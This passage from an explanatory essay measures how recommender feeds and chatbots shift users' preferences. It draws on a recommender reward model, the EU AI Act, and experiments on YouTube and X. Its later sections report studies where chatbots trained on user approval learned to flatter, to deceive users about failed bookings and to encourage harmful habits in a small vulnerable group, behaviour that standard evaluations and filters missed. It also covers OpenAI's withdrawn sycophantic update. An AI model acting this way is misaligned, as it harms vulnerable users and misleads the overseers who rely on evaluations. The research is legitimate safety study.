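$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{planning}} + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

Their recommender also has two parts. One earns +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it, while the other earns +1 when the user avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. For comparison, the researchers tested a recommender in which both parts were rewarded for engagement, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

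With the engagement-only recommender, most users for whom most content was addictive developed addiction-like behaviour, and users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Adding the part that discourages use made behaviour more balanced, but many users eventually left. Balanced use became more stable when both parts learned from every interaction. The researchers defined in advance which simulated states were healthy, so the result shows that a recommender can support a reflective preference its designers already know. The discouraging part also penalises any long session, including one the reflective self would have enjoyed to the end.

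It is debatable whether the reflective self should always take priority. Diana may have good reason to rest, and Derek's most considered ambition makes him miserable. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's perspective as a starting point without trying to prove that it is the true one. In their model, however, only the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user's decision to stay away is evidence of the reflective self's judgment, independent of anyone else's view of what is good for the user. The evidence is coarse, because the user keeps visiting whether a session is worth 7 or 0.1.

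### The designer as judge

Designers can also set the standard themselves, as with privileged reward. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) does this for a system that suggests places to visit. The system estimates the enjoyment of an outing minus the burden of getting there, and suggests the outing only if the probability that this difference is at least zero exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold leads to fewer bad outings but also fewer suggestions. Another version of the rule compares the suggestion with the best outing the person could have chosen.

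Such a rule can be computed from estimated preferences, and it gives the system an incentive to recommend nothing. But it takes those preferences as given. If an earlier feed had turned the gardener into a football fan, a trip to a match would easily satisfy the rule. To judge the shift itself, the designer would have to say which tastes people ought to have, or at least which changes to prevent.

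A company that does this is judging its own product. Carroll and colleagues point out that economic pressures will often conflict with users' well-being, and a platform could choose a definition of welfare that favours long sessions. Even an honest designer might impose values that users reject. In the designer's defence, every objective in the table already involves a choice about whose preferences count, and a platform that optimises clicks has made that choice without stating it. Carroll and colleagues add that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. They hope designers can find similarly acceptable compromises. Outsiders can criticise these compromises only if the designers state them.

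### The legal test of manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes the decision away from both the company and the individual user by prohibiting certain manipulative AI systems. The prohibition applies only when all of its several elements are present. Each element has some connection to things researchers could measure, but the Article sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

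| Element of the test | Evidence that could bear on it | What the Article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | The design, and whether training rewarded the influence | Whether a strategy that a system learned by itself is "purposeful" |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Experiments on what users understand and choose | How much distortion is material, and how much impairment is appreciable |
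| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Rates of that decision under the system and under an alternative | Which alternative to use |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Financial losses or injuries, for example | How much harm is significant |

The third element comes closest to an influence measure, because it compares what people did with what they would have done. Suppose users are randomly assigned to two feeds, and 5 percent place a first bet under one and 3 percent under the other. The first feed causes a net increase of two bettors per hundred users relative to the second. The experiment can't identify those two people, and the figure would be different with another comparison feed. Applying the law therefore requires a baseline, just as the measures in the earlier sections do.

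The test also differs from those measures because it concerns decisions and harm rather than preferences. The gardener's new taste for football would fall outside it, since watching football videos is hardly a significant harm. Bob's conversion would count only if the system had used one of the prohibited techniques and the conversion led him to a decision that caused significant harm, such as refusing medical treatment. A feed that changed his beliefs over several years without leading to any identifiable harmful decision could fall outside the prohibition.

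That gap is a serious weakness if the Article is meant to define harmful influence. It matters less if the Article is meant to ban the worst cases and allow ordinary persuasion, which also changes minds. A regulator can enforce such a ban without ranking every policy by how much it changes people's tastes. But a designer choosing between two lawful feeds needs to compare them in this way, and the Article doesn't help with that.

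## Testing influence measures on users of YouTube and X

Researchers have tested most of the measures described so far only on simulated users. Other teams have compared feeds on real users of YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). None of them calculated a drift score or $D$ for their participants, so their results can't confirm that either measure is valid. But the results give evidence about what a valid measure would have to predict and how much a feed's measured effect depends on the baseline, the outcome and the length of the study.

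Two of the studies concern YouTube. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) ran automated accounts on the site. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and let people choose what to watch.

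In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts X's algorithm selected with the newest posts from accounts people followed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's X feeds to change how much hostile political content they saw. In the longest of the five studies, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on one version of the feed.

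| Study | Intervention | Baseline | Main outcome | Duration | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | A bot follows YouTube's recommendations | A bot repeats a real user's viewing | Political slant of the videos watched | 60 videos, after 60 shared ones | 125 viewing histories |
| Liu and colleagues | Three of four recommendations match the last video's politics | Two of four match | Opinion on one policy, from 0 to 1 | One session, 23 minutes on average | 6,044 people in the three main experiments |
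| Milli and colleagues | Ten posts chosen by the algorithm | Ten newest posts from followed accounts | Reactions to each post, and whether people want such posts | One survey | 806 people |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down, or extra ones added | X's usual feed | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | 7 days, after 3 unchanged days | 1,256 people |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed | Political opinions, party hostility and accounts followed | 7 weeks | 4,965 people |

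### Bots that follow the recommendations

The number of clicks on recommendations doesn't show how much activity a recommender causes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who opens a page for winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates based on click counts attributed roughly 10 to 30 percent of sites' activity and revenue to recommenders, which probably overstates their effect.

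Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to make the missing comparison. They took 125 stretches of 120 YouTube videos each from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. For each stretch, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

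Each video received the political score of its channel, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define the user's preference as a difference between two bots:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user's own videos}} - y_{\text{recommended videos}}$$

For a right-wing viewer, a positive number means the user watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have recommended. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video (95 percent interval 0.027 to 0.032), 0.016 for random sidebar videos (0.013 to 0.019) and 0.047 for homepage videos (0.045 to 0.050). These figures are the constant terms of a regression, so they exclude the effect of what the user had watched before. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 or 0.003. For someone who had watched 20 of them and no centrist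 videos, the gap for the top sidebar video is about 0.09, or slightly more than one standard deviation.

So on average, YouTube served these viewers videos that were more moderate than the ones they chose for themselves. After a burst of several far-right videos in a row, users also went on to watch more partisan content than bots that followed the recommendations from the same point. Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that a burst signals a change in the user's preferences, and that the recommender isn't responsible for the partisan viewing that follows.

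But the burst may itself have changed the user. The experiment can't detect this because it uses bots, which have no tastes to change. It measures only what YouTube offers them.

The baseline has the same weakness as a drift score that starts from a long-standing user's "initial" preferences. The users in the panel watched videos on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, so earlier recommendations may already have changed their tastes. The subtraction counts any such change as the user's own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences, but the recommender may have helped to form those preferences.

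In another experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the new videos, however many far-right ones the bot had watched. The homepage changed more slowly, particularly after 120 far-right videos, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 new ones. So a user who no longer wants to see a topic can change the sidebar fairly quickly. But the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently at a normal pace.

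### Half a video of difference

Liu and colleagues measured people's opinions as well as their viewing. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage and, about a week later, watched up to five videos on the same issue. After each video they chose the next from four options. Some participants got balanced options, two in line with the last video and two opposed to it. Others got slanted options, three in line and one opposed. Everyone then answered the questions again.

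The slanted recommendations had almost no detectable effect on opinions. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on the scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Liu and colleagues calculated that the three experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting true effects of 0.02 to 0.04. For conservatives in the first experiment, the 95 percent interval extended to 0.04. An effect of that size would be equivalent to 16 percent of them moving one step on every five-point question.

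Those are tight limits, but they apply to a small difference in viewing. If a participant picks at random from balanced options, half of her four choices will match the politics of the first video on average. With slanted options, the chance of a match is 0.75 at her first choice, then 0.63, 0.56 and 0.53, because the slant follows whatever she watched last. The average is 0.62, so the slanted recommender changes only about half a video per person. Among real participants, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points for conservatives, or about half a video, and rose by 6 points for liberals, or about a quarter of a video.

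Larger differences in viewing did change opinions. Liu and colleagues also chose the moderates' first video at random. With slanted options, starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one made moderates' opinions slightly more conservative. For someone who picks at random, that change in the first video changes nearly two of the five videos watched. With balanced options, it changes only the first video, and the researchers found no discernible effect. These results fit the explanation that each video moves opinions a little and that a difference of half a video has too small an effect to detect.

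A fourth experiment gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Moderates' opinions depended on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative. Making the videos gradually more extreme had no detectable effect on moderates or anyone else, which is evidence against the popular idea that gradual escalation is especially persuasive, at least within one session.

Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for a persuasion experiment. In the comparable studies they reviewed, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some of those studies found clear effects. Their experiments are therefore good evidence against a recommender that radicalises most people in an afternoon, but they provide little evidence about influence over months. Liu and colleagues also didn't personalise the recommendations, so the system couldn't learn what persuades a particular person.

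### What people click and what they want to see

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users whether they wanted the posts the algorithm selected for them. In 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, reposting or lingering on a post for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each participant. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed through Twitter's data interface. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

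Overall, people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022), but they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005). If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, these p-values imply 95 percent intervals of about 0.01 to 0.11 and −0.31 to −0.05. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A ranking that increases use can therefore match people's stated wishes about political posts less well than showing the newest posts first.

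The algorithm also selected posts that were more hostile to the other party (by 0.24 standard deviations) and whose authors seemed angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations). After reading them, people felt worse about the other party (by 0.17 standard deviations; p < 0.001 for all three).

These answers can reveal wishes that clicks don't, but they describe one moment, so they can't show whether the feed has already changed what people want. To detect such a change, the platform would need answers from before it happened, or from similar people who had a different feed.

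Milli and colleagues also used the answers to rank posts, keeping the ten that each person wanted most from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and people's feelings about the two parties didn't differ significantly between the feeds. A recommender trained on stated wishes could therefore satisfy its users and still narrow what they see. Civil posts from the other side were perhaps rare among the 20, and people might have chosen some if the pool had been larger.

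Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison from single posts to general values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they labelled the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and related them to how strongly X promoted each post. They attribute the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with. If that is right, predicting engagement more accurately wouldn't remove the mismatch.

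### A week of fewer hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested whether people still report feeling worse about the other party after a week of hostile political posts, since the feeling just after reading a post might not last. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and a post counted as hostile if it had at least four. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as the pages loaded. In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics.

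Participants rated their feelings towards the other party in short surveys within the feed and again after the experiment. The brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Experiment | People | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth, within the feed | Change in warmth, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

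Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of 2 degrees to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also changed by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale while people were using the feed, but did not change significantly in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

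Adding 23 percent more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing 91 percent of them. The added posts may have been more potent because they took the reader's side. The true effects may also differ a great deal, since both intervals run from nearly 0 to more than 4 degrees. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain advised against overgeneralising from the size of the effect, because the experiment ran during a heated phase of the 2024 election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

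### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before. This produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people who had used the algorithmic feed.

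Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved political opinions to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. In the raw answers, the share of people with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33 to 41 percent. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations (p = 0.45), also to the right.

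The switching-off experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal of the effect of switching on. It had about three times as many participants as the switching-on experiment, and its interval, approximated as before, runs from −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have lowered the index by 0.12, far outside that range.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who didn't switch. Following an account also changes the chronological feed. Seven weeks after the switch, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) among those who had switched than among those who hadn't. When existing users of the algorithm switched it off, they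 kept following the accounts they had already found.

A platform that measured its influence by switching off the algorithm for a sample of users would therefore have found almost none. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is also why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. A chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's influence if the algorithm helped to decide whom the user follows. Milli and colleagues' baseline, the newest posts from followed accounts, has the same problem. As they acknowledge, past recommendations shape those posts, so comparing the two feeds can miss part of the algorithm's effect.

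The asymmetry might also come from differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality. For example, people who want control over their feed may react differently when they lose it.

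### Opinions, feelings and tastes

Carroll and colleagues' $u_t$ represents how much a user values each kind of item, which is different from her opinion about an issue such as the minimum wage. The gardener might start watching videos against the minimum wage because they make her angry, without agreeing with them. Or she might change her mind about the minimum wage after one good video and keep watching gardening videos. A measure of content preferences could be accurate in both cases and still fail to predict her political opinions.

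In several cases, the experiments changed one outcome without detectably changing another. In Liu and colleagues' third experiment, slanted recommendations after a liberal video kept moderates watching 7.3 minutes longer, without a detectable change in their opinions. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and hostility between parties (−0.004 standard deviations, p = 0.82). In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that political identity may take much longer to change than views on current issues.

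Immediate reactions also seem to be a poor guide to lasting ones. Milli and colleagues found that posts chosen by X's algorithm made people feel worse about the other party as they read them. Later that year, Gauthier and colleagues also compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, and found no change in party hostility after seven weeks. An influence measure that added up reactions to single posts would have wrongly predicted a change in hostility. If it tracked only feelings about parties, it would also have missed the change in policy opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found. X may have changed its algorithm between the studies, so comparing them gives a reason for caution about such measures but doesn't cleanly test one.

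Piccardi and colleagues' intervention changed people's feelings without significantly affecting how often they visited, reposted or liked. If so, a platform could reduce hostility without losing engagement. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the first version of the paper, these participants liked a smaller share of posts, 4.15 percent compared with 4.96, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

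None of the five studies estimated users' preferences over items before and after exposure. Liu and colleagues came closest, with the moderates who were offered equal numbers of liberal and conservative videos at every choice, whichever kind they had watched first. This design resembles Kanwal and Tran's proposal to compare people's choices in one fixed situation, although the particular videos could differ. Moderates who first watched a conservative video were neither more nor less likely to choose liberal videos later, so one video had no detectable effect on their taste in political content.

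A platform could use the same idea to validate a user model. It would assign people at random to two feeds, use the model to predict how their preferences would differ after three months, then show everyone the same slates and compare their choices with the prediction. The model would pass if it predicted the size and direction of the difference. Predicting clicks accurately within each feed wouldn't be enough, because a model can learn to do that from what each feed offers.

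### How small a shift an experiment can detect

Any such test needs enough people to separate a real shift from chance. Piccardi and colleagues' results can be used to work out how many. Suppose an experiment surveys $N$ people, half in each group, and their answers vary with a standard deviation of $s$ after adjusting for what they said beforehand. The standard error of the difference between the groups is $2s/\sqrt{N}$. The smallest true shift that the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

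$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate has a 50 percent chance of reaching that threshold, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance to 80 percent.

The experiment that reduced hostile posts had 727 people across its two groups. Its interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees implies a standard error of about 1 degree, which makes $s$ about 13.5 degrees. The smallest shift it could reliably detect was therefore 2.8 degrees, more than the 2.11 it found. If the true effect were exactly 2.11 degrees, an experiment of this size would reach significance only 56 percent of the time. Only estimates above about 2 degrees would be significant, so significant results from experiments this small tend to overstate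 the effect. The second experiment and the surveys within the feed gave results in the same direction, which makes it more likely that the effect is real, but its size remains uncertain.

Solving the formula for $N$ with the same $s$ gives the number of people needed for smaller shifts:

| Shift to detect, in degrees | People who must answer the survey |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 5,700 |
| 0.5 | 23,000 |
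| 0.1 | 570,000 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people. Academic teams can't recruit the numbers in the lower rows of this table. Liu and colleagues already had trouble recruiting enough participants and thought they were near the limit for studies that take so much of people's time.

A large platform could run a bigger test. The two Kuaishou feeds on which engineers tested OneRec have 400 million daily users. If a company that size put 1 percent of its users in each of two groups and one person in a hundred answered a survey, it would have 80,000 answers and could detect a shift of about 0.27 degrees. Clicks would give it far more data, but they don't measure what the survey measures. The company would also have to check that the feed each group saw didn't affect who answered. If one feed drove away the people it had upset, the survey would miss them.

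A null result over days doesn't rule out slow drift, which is much easier to detect by running an experiment for longer than by making it larger. Suppose a feed cools people's feelings towards the other party by 0.02 degrees a week. After five years the shift would be about 5 degrees, more than twice the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found. By the same formula, an experiment would need answers from about 14 million people to detect the change after one week, but only 5,300 after a year, when the shift had reached about 1 degree. People's feelings also change for other reasons during a year, so the answers would be noisier, but even if $s$ doubled, the experiment would need only about 21,000 people.

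Short-term effects don't always accumulate, either. If the effect Piccardi and colleagues found kept growing by 2.11 degrees a week, people would warm by 110 degrees in a year on a scale that ends at 100, so it must level off or fade. Researchers can only tell which by surveying people repeatedly. Surveys after one week and after seven weeks would show whether the shift was growing, but none of the five studies measured the same people's attitudes several times over a long period of exposure.

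### Separating reinforcement learning from the rest of the feed

A recommender never trained by reinforcement learning could have produced a shift in any of these experiments. Liu and colleagues set the slant of the recommendations, and Piccardi and colleagues' extension moved posts according to fixed rules. X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in many ways at once, since it adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, hides others and changes the order. Each of the ten predictions that Twitter used for ranking in 2023 concerned the response to a single post, so the ranking was closer to a myopic policy than to one that plans ahead. The YouTube bots recorded the recommendations of the whole system, and these records don't show which methods produced them.

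The worry about long-horizon training is also more specific than the question these studies tested. A feed could move opinions to the right because conservative posts get more clicks today, even if the system gains nothing from the change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues' result would look the same if the system had instead learned that users with right-leaning opinions are easier to engage later.

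To isolate the effect of planning, a platform would have to compare two recommenders that are identical except for the planning horizon. For instance, both could use the same catalogue, user model and reward, with a discount factor of 0 in one and 0.99 in the other. The platform would assign users at random and train each version only on data from its own group. If it pooled the data, as companies often do, the myopic version would learn from users whom the other version had already changed.

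This would approximate, in the real world, Evans and Kasirzadeh's comparison with a policy that has no incentive to change its users. It would still miss effects shared by both groups. For example, if creators made more football videos because the long-horizon version promoted them, both groups would see more football.

The experiment would probably also have to be large. Switching on X's whole algorithm shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect that Gauthier and colleagues could reliably detect with the roughly 1,200 people in that part of their study. If the horizon accounted for a tenth of that effect, a platform would need about 120,000 people to detect it.

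## Assistants trained on user feedback and the users an average hides

The experiments on YouTube and X compared whole feeds, so they couldn't show whether a recommender had *learned* to influence people. Researchers have studied learned influence more directly in chatbots that give advice. A developer can train a chatbot on its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up after a reply, much as a platform trains a recommender on clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users, then compared how the chatbot treated users who were easy to exploit with how it treated everyone else.

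### Simulated users who reward bad replies

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a harmful reply can earn approval:

| Setting | The user's situation | Reply that earns approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | A false confirmation, or a reason not to book |
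| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A nudge towards it, because the simulated user then has a good experience |
| Political questions | Holds a strong opinion | Agreement, however extreme the opinion |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and other language models played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a new batch of users.
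2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations become positive examples and the bottom sixteenth become negative ones.
4. A method called Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely.

The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made it behave well in nearly every setting. When all the users rewarded harmful replies, within a few rounds it learned to give them. Three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, did the same.

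None of this required long-term planning. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns didn't significantly increase harmful behaviour. However, Williams and colleagues found the longer training unstable, and they don't take the result as reassurance about better training methods.

### Singling out 2 percent of users

Most people who ask for help with a gambling habit would probably not give a chatbot high ratings for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of users. Users they call "gameable" gave high ratings to encouragement, and the rest gave high ratings to good advice. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users included a trait such as being gullible or depending too much on the chatbot.

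Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Given two descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits, it encouraged one user and not the other.

Such a small group can affect training because the method learns from extremes, using the top 6.25 percent of conversations as positive examples. If all the gameable users' conversations were in that top 6.25 percent, 2 percent of users would supply 32 percent of the positive examples.

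The chatbot also has to recognise these users. Suppose encouragement gains as much reward from a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. Encouragement then raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among other users. A description that calls the user gullible could easily be that strong.

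Further experiments tested weaker or stranger cues. When the researchers removed the descriptions and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the groups in one turn but did so easily in two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to distinguish the groups from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. In another version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red.

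These further experiments used equal numbers of gameable and other users, so even a slight cue could make encouragement earn more reward. They don't show that a chatbot would identify gameable users from equally weak cues if only 2 percent of users were gameable. The users were also simulated, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. The results show that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

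### The evaluations and filters that missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three standard evaluations on the trained chatbots. The first tests whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The second tests whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. The third gives it unfinished sentences and checks the completions for toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the remaining differences disappeared.

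These tests probably missed the behaviour because none of them includes the kind of user the chatbot had learned to exploit. A larger test of the same kind would therefore miss it too.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training made this problem worse. In therapy conversations, this data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even at up to 75 percent of the training data, but it improved the chatbots' scores on the evaluations. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbots safer than they were.

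The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but none clearly worked best. In booking assistance, the filtered chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking. The filter missed this even though the researchers gave it the tool's error message and instructed it to treat hidden errors as deception.

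In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter let through. A filter, like a penalty in training, depends on a judge, and the chatbot can improve its ratings by shifting towards harmful behaviour that the judge misses.

The study also relied on GPT-4o-mini to measure harm, which introduced another error. For milder topics such as overeating, the model rated encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. The same reply could therefore count as harmful for one user and harmless for another, which would exaggerate the gap between the groups. This may be a reasonable moral judgment, but it means the score depends partly on the user and not only on the reply.

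### What an average of 2 percent can mean

Suppose one chatbot harms the same 2 percent of its users in every conversation and never harms the rest. Another harms each user in 2 percent of conversations, at random. If everyone has ten conversations, the two have the same average:

| | Same users every time | Everyone occasionally |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of conversations | 2% | 2% |
| Users harmed at least once | 2% | 18% |
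| Harmful share for the worst-affected 2% of users | 100% | 2% |

These chatbots look equal in a report that gives only the average. The second looks nine times worse when we count users harmed at least once, but the first looks fifty times worse when we compare rates for the worst-affected users. Which chatbot is worse depends on how harm accumulates with repetition. For example, bad advice about gambling may do little harm once but could ruin someone who gets it every week.

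The average also depends on whether the developer counts users or conversations. If the 2 percent of users who are always harmed talk to the chatbot five times as often as other users, 9.3 percent of conversations are harmful.

Chance alone can make some users look worse affected than others. Every user of the second chatbot has a true rate of 2 percent, but with ten conversations per user, the unluckiest 2 percent of users would have harmful replies in about 19 percent of their conversations. To avoid this error, an auditor can use half of each user's conversations to find the worst-affected users and the other half to measure their rate.

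An auditor can also tell the two chatbots apart without knowing which group is at risk, by linking two conversations from each of 5,000 users. With either chatbot, about 100 users should have a harmful first conversation. The second conversation would also be harmful for all of those users with the first chatbot, but for only about 2 of them with the second.

Finding a small group requires a fairly large sample. An audit of 100 randomly chosen users has a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 percent, and it takes 149 users to reduce that chance below 5 percent. Much larger samples are necessary if the outcome is a gradual shift in attitudes. By the formula from the experiments on X, the number of people needed grows with the square of the precision required. If only a fraction $f$ of users shift by $\delta$, the average shift is $f\delta$, so

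$$N_{\text{average}} = \frac{N_{\text{group}}}{f^2}$$

Here $N_{\text{group}}$ is the number of people needed to detect the shift within the group. Detecting a shift of 2 degrees on the warmth scale took about 1,400 people. If only 2 percent of users shifted that much, the average would move by 0.04 degrees, and an experiment would need about 3.5 million people to detect it. A developer who could recognise the group in advance would need only 1,400 of its members and could find them among 70,000 users.

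Reporting by group therefore takes much less data, but the developer has to choose the right groups. Testing 50 groups at the usual 5 percent level produces about 2.5 false alarms. A standard correction lowers the level to 0.1 percent for each group, which roughly doubles the number of people needed in each. Even then, a list of groups based on age, income or mental health would not have included people whose favourite colour is red.

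### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model's responses were aimed at pleasing users, through flattery but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because these changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

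The tests before release fall into three groups:

- Offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour, generally looked good.
- In small live tests, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

None of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

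The live tests measured ratings, preferences between models and patterns of use. Because the training had rewarded users' ratings, higher ratings in the test couldn't show whether the model had become more helpful or better at winning approval. A small group of susceptible users would have made the result look better. Suppose a model raises its approval among 2 percent of users from 70 to 90 percent by encouraging their worst plans, and nothing changes for anyone else. Average approval then rises by 0.4 points, and a larger test would make the company more confident that this was an improvement. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2 percent would have been 10 million people.

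OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts whether some users were affected more than others. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But a longer horizon could also reward the model for slower forms of influence, such as making people depend on it.

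### Rating real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations from none to severe on three risks, which the paper calls *disempowerment potential*: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

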